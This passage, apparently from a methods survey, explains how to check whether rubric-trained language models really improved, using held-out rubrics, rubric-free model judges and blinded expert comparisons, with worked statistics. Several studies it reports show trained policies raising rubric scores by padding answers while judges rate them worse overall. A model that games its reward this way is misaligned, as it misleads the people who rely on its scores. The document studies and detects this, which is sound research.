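Appropriateness is also only one part of quality. The base model scored well on it partly because its answers were short and cautious, but they missed most of the example-specific criteria. Someone who wanted a thorough overview might prefer the longer answer. But the consensus criteria seem closer to what matters for a parent deciding whether to take a baby to hospital.

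The researchers also tried a short held-out rubric outside medicine. They trained a separate policy for each of four fields and graded its answers on the same four criteria, which they had fixed before training finished. The criteria required an answer to deal with the main request first, fit the user's situation, avoid unhelpful or repeated material, and separate supported claims from uncertain ones. The table compares the change on these criteria with the change on a standard benchmark in each field.

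| Field | Benchmark | Change in benchmark score | Change on the four criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | HealthBench | +5.8 | −28.9 |
| Science | ResearchQA | +11.1 | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | Arena-Hard v2 | +4.4 | −7.1 |
| Writing | WritingBench | +15.3 | +16.0 |

The benchmark scores rose in all four fields, while the four-criterion score fell in three and rose in writing. That rise shows that the criteria don't penalise every trained policy.

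People proposing an alternative to standard rubric training wrote these criteria, which put a lot of weight on focus. On 100 science prompts per seed, the share of answers that avoided unhelpful or repeated material fell by about 35 points, and the share that fitted the user's situation fell by 14 to 18. The share that dealt with the main request rose by 1. So in science, the policy still answered the question but added a lot of extra material. Whether that makes the answers worse depends on how much the reader minds the length, and a held-out rubric can't settle this because it only applies the weights its writers chose.

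### HealthBench as a check on two training judges

A held-out rubric can also detect judge error, as it did in the two medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, which differed only in the training judge. Every 50 steps, the policy answered the same 1,000 HealthBench prompts. GPT-4.1, which was neither a training judge nor on the reference panel, graded the answers on HealthBench's own rubrics.

The base model scored 0.214. Under the weak judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. Under the strong judge, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at the end.

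The weak-judge policy lost about a fifth of the gain it had made by step 200, although the paper's text gives the loss as a quarter. Part of this decline may be chance, because it is small and is measured from the highest of ten noisy scores, which is usually a little too high. The gap of 0.039 between the two runs at step 450 is more convincing, but it comes from one run per judge.

A benchmark like this changes both the judge and the criteria, so a disappointing score doesn't show whether the training judge or the training rubric was at fault. Here, the reference panel's verdicts on the original rubrics point to judge error. Without those verdicts, the HealthBench curve would be equally consistent with an incomplete rubric.

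### Gains that carried over

Some policies do improve on rubrics unrelated to their training. Mehta and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 900 prompts from ComplexConstraints, a collection of tasks that each have many requirements. For example, a task might be to write a business email that satisfies twenty conditions, some of them unstated. Experts wrote 10 to 40 criteria per prompt, and the reward was the share of those criteria that the answer met.

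On held-out ComplexConstraints prompts, the share of criteria met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. These prompts were new, but their rubrics came from the same company and process as the training rubrics. Two benchmarks by other teams provide stronger evidence. On Meta's AdvancedIF, which tests whether models follow complex instructions, the pass rate rose from 28.2% to 36.6%. On MultiChallenge, which tests longer conversations, it rose from 41.1% to 51.2%, even though every training prompt was a single message. Mehta and colleagues trained with only one seed and warn against relying on the exact numbers. The gains on these two benchmarks are still hard to explain as overfitting to the original criteria or judge, since each benchmark has its own criteria and judge.

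It is tempting to divide 8.4 by 15.5 and conclude that 54% of the improvement was real and the other 46% was overfitting. Mehta and colleagues do not do this, and the ratio wouldn't support it. The two numbers measure different things. The first is the rise in the share of whole tasks passed, and a task counts as passed only if the answer meets every criterion. The second is the rise in the share of individual criteria met. If a task has $n$ criteria and the model meets each one independently with probability $p$, it passes the whole task with probability $p^n$. The same improvement in $p$, from 0.579 to 0.734, then produces very different gains:

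| Criteria per task | Tasks passed before | Tasks passed after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.9% | 73.4% | 15.5 |
| 2 | 33.5% | 53.9% | 20.4 |
| 5 | 6.5% | 21.3% | 14.8 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 4.5% | 4.1 |
| 19 | 0.003% | 0.3% | 0.3 |

Real criteria are not independent, so the exact figures would differ. But a policy that has not overfit could still have a ratio above 1 or close to 0, depending only on how many criteria each task has.

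The ratio would be hard to interpret even if both benchmarks used the same statistic. They contain different kinds of prompts, and a model may have more to learn about one kind than the other. They also differ in difficulty, and nothing in the data determines whether improvement should be measured against the starting score or against the room left for improvement. The policy improved slightly more on AdvancedIF than on ComplexConstraints relative to its starting score (30% against 27%), but much less relative to the room left for improvement (12% against 37%).

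One way around the problem is to compare the trained policy with an ordinary model on both ComplexConstraints and AdvancedIF. On the held-out ComplexConstraints prompts, the policy came within half a point of Qwen3-235B, a model about 60 times its size that had not received this training. If Qwen3-235B also scored about 37% on AdvancedIF, as the trained policy did, the policy would have caught up on both, with little sign of overfitting. If Qwen3-235B scored 55%, much of the policy's progress would be specific to ComplexConstraints. Mehta and colleagues report Qwen3-235B's score only on their own tasks, so this comparison remains to be made.

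In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) kept training and evaluation separate from the start. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search for sources and write long reports with citations. To make the training data, a language model broke a topic into smaller questions, searched Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers for documents that answered them, and used the results to write both the research question and its rubric. The evaluation used three outside benchmarks with their own questions, criteria and grading procedures. The trained model also searched the live web in testing, whereas in training it had searched a local collection of documents.

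The model's average score on the three benchmarks rose from 40.6 to 68.3, but only part of this gain came from rubric training. Zhu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 200 sample reports, which raised the average to 60.8. Reinforcement learning added the remaining 7.5 points. Half of its reward came from the rubric, and the other half came from correct formatting, good citations and enough searching.

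On ScholarQA-CS2, a test of scientific reports, the score rose from 79.5 to 86.0 during reinforcement learning. The overall score is the average of four parts, and the two that measure citations account for about 4.6 of the 6.5 points gained. The benchmark's questions were new to the policy, but training had directly rewarded citation, one of the skills the benchmark measures. On DeepResearch Bench, comprehensiveness rose by 7.9 points and readability by only 2.4, which is roughly what one would expect from a reward that favors content.

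A benchmark built separately from the training data can also share sources with it. ResearchQA, the third benchmark, takes its questions and criteria from survey articles, and some of the same literature may well be among the scientific papers used to create the training data. That overlap would be milder than training on the benchmark's own rubrics.

### When the benchmark supplies the training criteria

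For the medical experiment in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani and colleagues wrote 13 general reward criteria based on HealthBench's own evaluation rubrics. They trained Qwen3-4B on part of HealthBench and tested it on the rest. The method adds criteria to the reward one at a time, and a frozen copy of the base model compares the policy's answers in pairs on each criterion.

The score improved by 14.6% on the full benchmark and by 25.4% on the consensus subset. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the same base model lost more than half its score on the consensus criteria after training on RubricHub. The studies differ in method, judge and prompts, so the contrast can't be attributed to the criteria alone. But HealthBench tested the RubricHub-trained policy on new criteria and the other policy mainly on new prompts, especially in the consensus subset, where the same 34 criteria recur across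 prompts.

The comparison between training methods is still informative. Standard rubric training improved the score by 8.3% on the full benchmark and 7.5% on the consensus subset, while training on each prompt's own HealthBench rubric improved it by 13.5% and 10.5%. Access to the benchmark's criteria therefore doesn't guarantee a large gain, and the new method seems to make better use of them. The experiment cannot show whether the policy would also do better on medical criteria from another source.

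Adding a single criterion to the training rubrics can be enough to compromise a held-out rubric. In one experiment, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* added a fixed criterion to every training rubric, which required the answer to respond to the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness after training rose from 26.0 to 34.2, with no loss of coverage. The improvement may be real, and adding the criterion may well be a good idea. But the paper leaves it out of its proposed method because it is nearly the same as the physicians' criteria. Once it is in the reward, a higher score on those criteria is weaker evidence that the policy has improved in ways that training didn't reward.

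### Held-out rubrics of the same form

The main weakness of this kind of test is that a held-out rubric can have the same gap as the training rubric, even when the two have different authors. In Mahmoud and colleagues' strong-judge run, the HealthBench score rose by about 0.10 and stayed there. But when judges compared the trained and base models' answers to HealthBench prompts without a rubric, they preferred the base model on 57% of the prompts with a clear winner.

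The likely reason is that both rubrics share the bias toward added material. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this bias by having a language model classify the criteria in each. In a sample from RubricHub, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a warning or a clear style, and 8.6% to criteria that require the answer to be free of errors or unwanted material. HealthBench is more balanced, but its split is still 76.1% to 22.5%. During training, the share of HealthBench's "presence" criteria that the policy met rose from 41% to 49%, while its score on the others stayed at 71%. A policy that has learned to add material will do better on any rubric of this form, even one written independently.

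A tester can check in advance what a held-out rubric can detect by deliberately damaging some good answers. Zhu and colleagues did this to compare two ways of writing training rubrics. They took 750 reports and replaced three to five facts in each with plausible errors, such as a wrong date or name. Rubrics built from source documents failed to score the original above the damaged copy in 46 cases, and rubrics written from the question and search results failed in 99. The same method would work for other kinds of damage, such as deleting the emergency advice from good medical answers or burying it under several paragraphs of accurate but unnecessary detail. If the damage barely changes the score, a rising score on that rubric is not evidence that a trained policy has avoided the same fault.

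## Comparing answers with model judges that see no rubric

In a rubric-free comparison, a judge reads the prompt and two answers, one from the base model and one from the trained policy, and decides which is better.

A judge that sees no rubric can catch faults that the rubric leaves out. Suppose the long chest-pain answer also recommends a dangerous dose of aspirin. The rubric has no criterion about aspirin, so the answer still scores 11/16. A judge comparing the two whole answers can mark the long one down for the aspirin, and can also decide that the danger of leaving the user at home outweighs the useful explanation. A rubric has to settle such trade-offs in advance, through its weights. But the judge's verdict depends on its own priorities, which can't be seen from a preference alone.

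### Procedure

Both models answer the same prompts under the same settings. The tester removes anything that identifies the models, labels the answers A and B, and keeps the training rubric out of the judge's instructions. The judge then compares each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time.

Swapping the order of the answers matters because many judges favour an answer for its position. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs in both orders and had to pick a winner. The swap changed the winner in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120B and in up to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. A judge that picked at random would change its winner half the time.

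If the judge gives a graded preference instead of just a winner, the two orders can separate its opinion from its position bias. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) scores each verdict from +2 ("A much better") to −2 ("B much better"). Let $q$ be the judge's preference for one particular answer and $b$ its bias toward slot A. With that answer in slot A the score is $v_1=q+b$, and with it in slot B the score is $v_2=-q+b$, so

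$$q=\frac{v_1-v_2}{2},\qquad b=\frac{v_1+v_2}{2}$$

An answer that gets "much better" in slot A and a tie in slot B has $q=1$ and $b=1$, which indicates a slight real preference plus a slight bias. This calculation assumes that the bias adds to the preference, an assumption that fails near the ends of the scale.

The tester also needs to decide in advance how to handle ties and verdicts that change when the answers are shown in the opposite order. Published rules differ. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* drops tied and inconsistent pairs, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends counting an inconsistent verdict as a tie, and *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) picks the winner at random. Mahmoud and colleagues have the judge rate both answers from 1 to 7 and average the ratings over the two orders.

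How inconsistent pairs are handled can change the reported win rate. Suppose that out of 100 pairs, the base model wins 40 in both orders, the trained policy wins 20 in both orders, and the verdict on the other 40 depends on the order. Dropping the inconsistent pairs gives the base model a win rate of 40/60, or 67%. Counting them as ties worth half a win each gives it 60%, and picking their winners at random gives the same result on average. Dropping them does little harm if the only question is which model is better. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons responsible for most of the inconsistency often matter least for ranking. But leaving out close pairs makes the better model's lead look larger than it is.

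Model judges can favour their own answers even when the answers are anonymous. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinicians' questions and then rank all eight unlabelled answers to each. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, and the preference persisted with and without a rubric. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found a similar preference for answers from a judge's own model family. Much of this bias should cancel out when the base model and the trained policy are versions of one model, but it is still best to avoid judges from the training judge's family.

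### The same judges with and without the rubric

The clearest use of the method is in Mahmoud and colleagues' strong-judge medical run, where the reference panel had confirmed most of the gain in the training score. The same three panel models compared the final policy's answers with the base model's on 500 prompts. They preferred the final policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% without it. The answers and the judges were the same, so the reversal comes from the instructions.

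The individual judges preferred the base model on 68% to 73% of prompts. The panel's figure is higher because a majority vote tends to widen the margin when the judges all favor the same model.

Rubric scoring and the judges without the rubric both produced a clear winner on 432 of the prompts, and they agreed on only 27.8% of these. The judges usually chose the base model's answer, whichever answer the rubric favoured. They chose it on 82% of the prompts where the rubric favoured the trained model's answer (304 of 373) and on 86% of those where it favoured the base model's (51 of 59). The rubric's verdict on a prompt therefore had almost no bearing on which answer the judges preferred, so the low agreement does not show that a high rubric score is a warning sign.

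HealthBench's physician-written rubrics did somewhat better. Judges without a rubric chose the base model's answer 74% of the time when the rubrics favoured it, and 49% of the time when the rubrics favoured the trained model's answer.

The judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. The last column shows the same comparison on HealthBench prompts.

| Quality | Base model | Trained policy | Change | Change on HealthBench |
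|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The policy's answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. All three judges rated the longer answers higher on completeness but lower on correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality.

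Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the only judge to compare all four training runs, and it rated the base model higher in every case. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points under the weak training judge and by 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The science run with the strong judge came closest to parity, but the trained policy still won only 37.6% of comparisons (the remainder may include some ties). A more accurate training judge removed more than half of the loss in medicine and about four-fifths in science. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rest comes from rubrics that mostly reward adding material.

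### Four fields and two judges

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* applied the method more widely, in medicine, science, dialogue and writing. In each field, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna compared the base model with policies from three training seeds on 100 prompts per seed. "Undecided" covers ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. The last column averages the three seeds.

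| Field | Judge | Base model wins | Trained policy wins | Undecided | Base model's share of decided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 136 | 71 | 93 | 65.7% |
| Medicine | GPT-5.6 Luna | 229 | 16 | 55 | 93.6% |
| Science | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 | 262 | 35 | 1.2% |
| Science | GPT-5.6 Luna | 151 | 15 | 134 | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45 | 138 | 117 | 24.3% |
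| Dialogue | GPT-5.6 Luna | 81 | 99 | 114 | 44.9% |
| Writing | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 292 | 8 | 0.0% |
| Writing | GPT-5.6 Luna | 4 | 266 | 30 | 1.4% |

The medical result agrees with that of Mahmoud and colleagues. Across the two studies, judges from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek all preferred the base model to a policy trained on medical rubrics. DeepSeek's 65.7% preference is the least certain because it has a standard deviation of 13.2 points across only three seeds, so another seed could plausibly give a result near 50%. Both studies trained Qwen models on RubricHub rubrics, and other medical rubrics might give a different result.

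In writing, the trained policy won almost every decided pair under both judges, so the method at least doesn't automatically favour the base model. However, model judges can agree about writing far more than people do. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a panel of model judges preferred the story from a reasoning model in 59 of 60 pairs, while human readers preferred it 55.2% of the time. A win rate near 100% is therefore good evidence that the writing changed in a way model judges like, but much weaker evidence that readers would notice a large improvement.

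Science is the hardest case. One judge gave the base model 1.2% of decided pairs and the other gave it 90.3%, on the same answers and with the same instructions. A tester who used only DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have reported that training was an almost complete success, and one who used only GPT-5.6 Luna would have reported the opposite. Swapping the order gives no warning of this, since the percentages already leave out every inconsistent verdict. (Luna was less decisive, though. It left 134 of the 300 pairs undecided.)

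The judges may well have detected the same differences between the answers but weighted them differently. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had graded these answers on the paper's short held-out rubric. Among the pairs where it preferred the trained policy, it graded only 0–1% of the policy's answers as avoiding unhelpful or repeated material, compared with 35–42% of the base model's. It therefore preferred the trained answers despite marking nearly all of them as padded. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* concludes that DeepSeek-V4-Pro treated the extra completeness as worth the length and GPT-5.6 Luna did not.

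Disagreements of this kind seem to be common. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 judges to compare about 50,000 pairs of answers, both overall and on individual attributes such as clarity and detail. After two judges with severe position bias were excluded, judges that chose different overall winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. For one pair of home-workout plans, all 19 remaining judges found plan B more specific, and every judge with a consistent view found it more insightful, but the 19 split 8 to 11 on which plan was better.

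Agreement was much lower on factual accuracy, at 64.2%. Some of the disagreement in science could therefore be about which answers were correct, a question that has a right answer.

If the judges differ only in how much weight they give completeness, adding more model judges won't resolve the disagreement, because the majority would depend on which models the tester chose. The tester can report the split and its apparent cause, but the people who will read the answers have to decide whether they want thorough answers or focused ones.

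The science results of Mahmoud and colleagues are also less secure than their medical results because GPT-5.4 was the only judge. It comes from the same developer as GPT-5.6 Luna, and a judge that weighted criteria as DeepSeek does might have preferred the trained policy.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained another medical policy with an alternative reward that groups related criteria, and here too the judges disagree on whether this policy is better than the base model. GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the base model in 80.2% of decided pairs, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in only 33.1%. Both judges agree that the usual training made the medical model worse.

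### Criteria in the judge's instructions

"Rubric-free" means free of the training rubric. The judge still receives instructions, and these can contain criteria of their own.

Mahmoud and colleagues' prompt defines completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety, and describes what different ratings mean. The judge rates all five before giving an overall rating. Under the prompt, a long list with several errors should score lower than a shorter answer that is fully accurate. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instructs its judges to consider, in order, whether an answer addresses the question, fits the person asking, is accurate and avoids unnecessary length.

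These are sensible things to want from an answer. But the researchers who wrote the prompts suspected that rubric training produces long, padded answers, and they told the judge to penalise padding. The result only partly tests that suspicion, because the suspicion also shaped the judge's instructions.

The ratings from Mahmoud and colleagues give a rough idea of how much this matters. On the original prompts, ratings for the five qualities fell by an average of 0.79 points, or 0.26 if conciseness is left out. On HealthBench prompts, leaving out conciseness turns an average fall of 0.24 into a rise of about 0.05. The judges didn't calculate their overall ratings this way, so these averages don't show what the judges would have preferred under another prompt. The averages do suggest that the HealthBench result depends heavily on how much a reader values brevity, and that the result on the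 original prompts depends on it less.

Length affects the factual ratings too, because the scale counts errors. A rating of 5 means one or two incorrect claims and a 3 means three or four, so a fall of 0.85 corresponds to nearly one more incorrect claim per answer. An answer almost three times as long can easily contain another error even if each claim is as reliable as before. That error is still bad for a patient who acts on it, but the lower rating doesn't show that the policy's individual claims became less accurate.

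There is a reasonable case for mentioning length in the judge's instructions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that judges systematically prefer longer answers and recommends telling them to penalise unnecessary length. Without such an instruction, a judge might reward the same padding as the rubric. However, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench, a standard set of conversations, though it cautions against assuming the same elsewhere. If a judge has no length bias, the instruction could make it favour shorter answers.

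An instruction to consider unnecessary length doesn't determine which policy the judge prefers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro received this instruction in all four fields and still preferred the trained policy in three of them.

Rewording a judge's instructions can change its verdicts even when the criteria stay the same. *JudgeSense* (2026) gave 25 judges 880 items with two versions of the same instruction. Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, even after allowing for how often a judge disagrees with itself on an identical prompt. In a small ten-question test, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that rewording changed the majority verdict on several questions.

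A tester can easily check for this by rerunning the comparison with a minimal prompt, such as "Which answer would be more useful to this person?", and with a prompt that doesn't mention length. If the base model still wins, the preference does not depend on the instruction. If it wins only when the prompt penalises length, the policy's answers are longer and the verdict depends on whether the extra length is a fault.

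### When the judges report a small gain

Bansal and colleagues found no reversal. They trained a small model to rewrite users' questions as search queries. Fixed models then retrieved passages and wrote the answers. One version of the reward measured only whether the search found the right passages. Three others added a rubric score for the query, each with a different weight. The rubric's criteria were drawn from experts' explanations.

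Two judges that had no part in training, OpenCompass and Mistral-7B, then saw a reference answer and rated each final answer separately from 1 to 10. Their instructions listed correctness, completeness and relevance, but not length. With the scores divided by 10, adding the rubric raised the average from 0.743 to about 0.755 when the system used three passages, and from 0.753 to between 0.759 and 0.762 when it used ten. These gains of 0.006 to 0.012 equal about a tenth of a point on the judges' original scale.

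Bansal and colleagues don't report confidence intervals, but their evaluation set has about 9,000 questions. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.3, which is only a guess, the standard error of the difference between two runs would be about 0.0045, treating the two runs' answers as independent samples. A gain of 0.012 would be hard to attribute to the choice of questions, but a gain of 0.006 could easily be chance. Comparing the scores question by question would probably reduce the error, because the runs use the same questions.

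Variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because Bansal and colleagues trained each version only once. With three passages, the averages for the three rubric weights differ by only 0.0006, which suggests training is fairly stable. With ten passages they differ by 0.0029, about half the smallest gain. But all three gains are measured against the same run without a rubric. If that run happened to turn out badly, all three gains would be too large, so they are not independent evidence of an improvement.

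The agreement between the two judges is also weaker support than it seems. Bansal and colleagues take an average disagreement of about 0.12 as a sign that the judges score independently, but about 0.11 of that comes from Mistral-7B giving higher scores on average.

A better reason to believe the larger gain is that it fits the search results. With three passages, the search found one containing the answer for 71.9% of questions without the rubric and about 74% with it. If finding such a passage raises an answer's score by 0.6, finding one for two more questions in every hundred raises the average by 0.012. The improvement is probably real, though repeating the training a few times would give stronger evidence than adding another judge.

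The problem seen in medicine is also less likely in this setting. The policy writes only the search query, and a fixed model instructed to be concise writes the answer, so the policy cannot directly pad the text that the judges read.

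## How to run a blinded expert comparison and how reliable it is

When model judges disagree about the same answers, as they did in science, researchers can run a blinded expert comparison, in which people who know the subject compare the answers without being told which system wrote each one.

### Experts, prompts and opponents

An expert here is someone who does the task for a living or normally checks the work of those who do. Their specialty can matter as much as their qualifications. In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) recruited two orthopaedic surgeons and two family physicians. The surgeons valued exhaustive answers, while the family physicians wanted the main point first and fewer tests. If the researchers had recruited only one of these groups, they could easily have mistaken that specialty's preferences for quality. People who wrote the rubric or trained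 the policy should not take part, because they know what a trained answer looks like.

The prompts should be a random sample of those the policy will receive in use, excluding any from its training data. A tester who picks prompts after reading the answers can produce almost any result. Experts may skip prompts outside their field, but they should decide which to skip before they see the answers.

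The trained policy should mainly be compared with the base model, using the same instructions and settings, since only this comparison shows whether training helped. If the policy beats a model trained with another method on 70% of prompts, both may still be worse than the base model. A comparison with a commercial model is useful to someone choosing a product, but the two models differ in much more than rubric training. Including the base model with an added instruction to be thorough can also help. If experts like those answers as much as the trained policy's, adding the instruction was as effective as training.

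The tester should also choose the checkpoint in advance, because the best result from several checkpoints is probably partly luck.

### Hiding which answer is which

*SurveyLens* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of the basic procedure. In it, 22 researchers from outside computer science compared literature surveys by 11 AI systems. A web page showed them the topic and two surveys, labelled only "Response A" and "Response B", and they chose A, B or a tie. Each researcher judged 50 pairs. In fields with several experts, each pair of systems appeared in both orders. This works better for human judges than seeing the same pair twice, because they may remember their first verdict.

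The experts should not see the training rubric either. Someone who has just graded ten answers with a checklist may keep counting its items when comparing answers. Nagar and colleagues avoided this by collecting their physicians' preferences before showing them any rubrics.

Experts can sometimes tell which model wrote an answer even when the labels are anonymous. In the strong-judge medical run of Mahmoud and colleagues, the trained policy's answers were nearly three times as long as the base model's. An expert who knows that the study compares a model before and after training will probably work out within a few pairs which answers are which, and may then rate them on that basis instead of on their quality. The physicians in *CLR-voyance* also noticed stray Chinese characters in the trained model's answers, which came from its Qwen base model. These characters would identify the trained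 model in a comparison with GPT-5, but perhaps not in one with its own base model.

The tester can tell experts only that they are comparing answers, mix in pairs from other systems, and display every answer in the same font and layout. At the end, the tester should ask each expert to guess which answers came from the trained policy. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, the blinding has at least partly failed, although correct guesses don't show that recognizing the policy's answers changed any verdicts.

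Matching the answers on length removes the most obvious clue, along with any advantage that an answer gets just for being long. It can also remove the very thing the tester wants to measure. If training taught the policy to pad its answers, a comparison of equally long answers will miss the padding. Each way of matching has its own distortion:

- Keeping only the pairs that happen to have similar lengths selects prompts on which the policy was unusually brief or the base model unusually wordy.
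- Cutting long answers short removes their conclusions.
- Asking the policy for a shorter answer changes what it writes.

The main comparison should therefore use the natural answers, because that shows which ones experts prefer. A supplementary comparison of length-matched answers can show whether experts see any difference besides length.

### What to ask

Experts should give their overall preference before they see any questions about accuracy, completeness, focus and safety, because seeing a list of qualities affects what they look for, just as it does for a model judge. The specific questions are worth the extra time because an expert may prefer a long answer in spite of its errors or without noticing them, and the overall preference doesn't show which.

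A preference also doesn't show whether either answer is any good. In *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) asked 21 investment bankers how close AI-made spreadsheets, slides and reports came to something they would send to their boss. In 172 evaluations, the bankers never chose "sendable as-is". When experts compare answers from a rubric-trained policy and its base model, one could easily be clearly better even though both are unusable.

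Experts should be able to declare a tie, since a forced choice between equal answers only adds noise. The tester should report wins, losses and ties separately. Experts also need enough time to check an answer as well as read it, and the tester should record how long they take.

### How many pairs and how many experts

Suppose the trained policy wins 70 of 100 independent pairs. The 95% margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/100}$, or about 9 percentage points, so the true win rate is plausibly between 61% and 79%.

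When planning a study, the tester needs to know how many pairs will reveal a preference of a given size. If the true win share is $p$, the number of decided pairs (those without a tie) that gives an 80% chance of detecting it with a two-sided 5% test is approximately

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times0.5+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

| True win share | Pairs needed, one expert each | Pairs needed, three experts each | Total verdicts from three experts |
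|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 418 | 1,254 |
| 60% | 194 | 104 | 312 |
| 70% | 47 | 26 | 78 |
| 80% | 20 | 11 | 33 |

Ties add to these numbers. If experts call 30% of pairs a tie, getting 194 decided pairs takes about 278 comparisons.

Three experts who judge the same pair do not supply three independent results. If one answer contains an obvious error, all three will probably reject it. The usual correction is the design effect,

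$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of verdicts on each pair and $\rho$ measures how much more alike two verdicts on the same pair are than two verdicts on different pairs. With three experts and $\rho=0.3$, which the table assumes, the design effect is 1.6. Dividing by it, 300 verdicts on 100 pairs carry about as much information as 188 independent ones. For a 70% win share the margin is then 6.6 points, compared with 5.2 for 300 independent verdicts.

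If expert time is the main constraint, it is better to have experts judge new pairs of answers than to collect extra verdicts on pairs already judged. Some pairs still need verdicts from more than one expert, so that the report can show how often experts agree.

Verdicts from one expert are also related, since each person has habits and tastes. The same formula applies, with $m$ now the number of pairs per expert, and the effect can be much larger. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, collected 1,530 preferences from 51 lawyers, about 30 each. The lawyers chose the output that was meant to be better 66.9% of the time. If all the verdicts were independent, the margin would be 2.4 points. Yang and colleagues instead calculated the interval by resampling whole lawyers, which gave 62.2% to 71.5%, about twice as wide. This implies a design effect of roughly 3.9 and a $\rho$ of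 about 0.1, so the 1,530 verdicts were worth only about 390 independent ones. (Each lawyer compared the same three outputs with one another, which probably accounts for some of this.)

With the same $\rho$, four experts who each judge 100 pairs would have a design effect of 10.9, so their 400 verdicts would be worth about 37 independent ones. Having each expert judge more pairs can't make up for having a small panel.

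### Lawyers and outputs of known order

To find out how often experts are right, a researcher needs pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. *JudgmentBench* creates these pairs by telling a model to write better and worse answers. Yang and colleagues took 30 tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a court brief, from a private benchmark of the legal AI company Harvey. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote outputs for each task at three levels, under instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work on six qualities, including precision, completeness and willingness to take a position.

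The lawyers had a median of 10 years' experience. A lawyer scored the three outputs with Harvey's expert-written rubric on one task and compared three outputs in pairs on the next. No lawyer used both methods on the same task.

| Measure | Direct preference | Rubric scoring |
|---|---|---|
| How often the intended better output came out ahead (50% is chance) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Correlation with the intended ranking, after pooling the lawyers | 0.91 | 0.15 |
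| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Direct preference was faster and more accurate. The rubrics did badly mainly because they rarely separated the outputs. In about three-quarters of single-criterion comparisons, both outputs received the same points. Other rubrics might do better, and these results come from outputs that no one had optimized to satisfy the rubric.

Pooling explains how single verdicts can be only 67% accurate while the correlation is 0.91. Each pair of levels on a task received about 17 verdicts. If the verdicts were independent and each had a 66.9% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 93% of the time. In fact, the pooled preferences put 82 of the 90 pairs in the intended order. A tester can therefore use individually unreliable experts to find out which of two systems is better, as long as their errors are unrelated, because pooling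 does not remove errors they share.

Agreement between the lawyers was modest. A lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time, and two lawyers picked at random agreed 55.3% of the time. Two independent verdicts that are each right 66.9% of the time would agree about as often, since $0.669^2+0.331^2=0.557$. These figures describe agreement about quality levels, because the lawyers usually saw different versions of the outputs. For rubric scores, Yang and colleagues measured agreement on identical outputs and found a reliability of 0.44, where 1 is perfect. This reliability isn't comparable with the lawyers' agreement rates, so the study doesn't show which method produces more agreement.

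The "known" order is also only the order the instructions asked for. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience found the variation realistic, but GPT-5.4 chose the output intended to be better in only 69 of 100 pairs of excellent and good outputs, and in 67 of 100 pairs of good and intermediate ones. Some outputs intended to be better may not have been, and nobody knows what score a perfect judge would get.

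### How much of the preference was for length

The bigger problem with *JudgmentBench* is that the intended better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. A judge who always picked the longer text would have chosen the intended output more often than any of the lawyers did. Claude Opus 4.8 chose it 89% of the time, but because of the length difference, this is weak evidence that it judges legal work better than lawyers do.

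Yang and colleagues tested this by reversing the lengths. Twelve of the lawyers returned to 300 pairs they had already judged. The excellent output was the same, but Claude had rewritten the weaker one so that it was now longer than the excellent one by as much as it had been shorter. For example, if the excellent output had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version had about 2,000. The lawyers had preferred the excellent output in 70.3% of these pairs, and now they preferred it in 43.7%.

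A simple model splits the original preference into a part associated with length, $L$, and a remainder, $Q$:

$$0.703=0.5+Q+L,\qquad 0.437=0.5+Q-L$$

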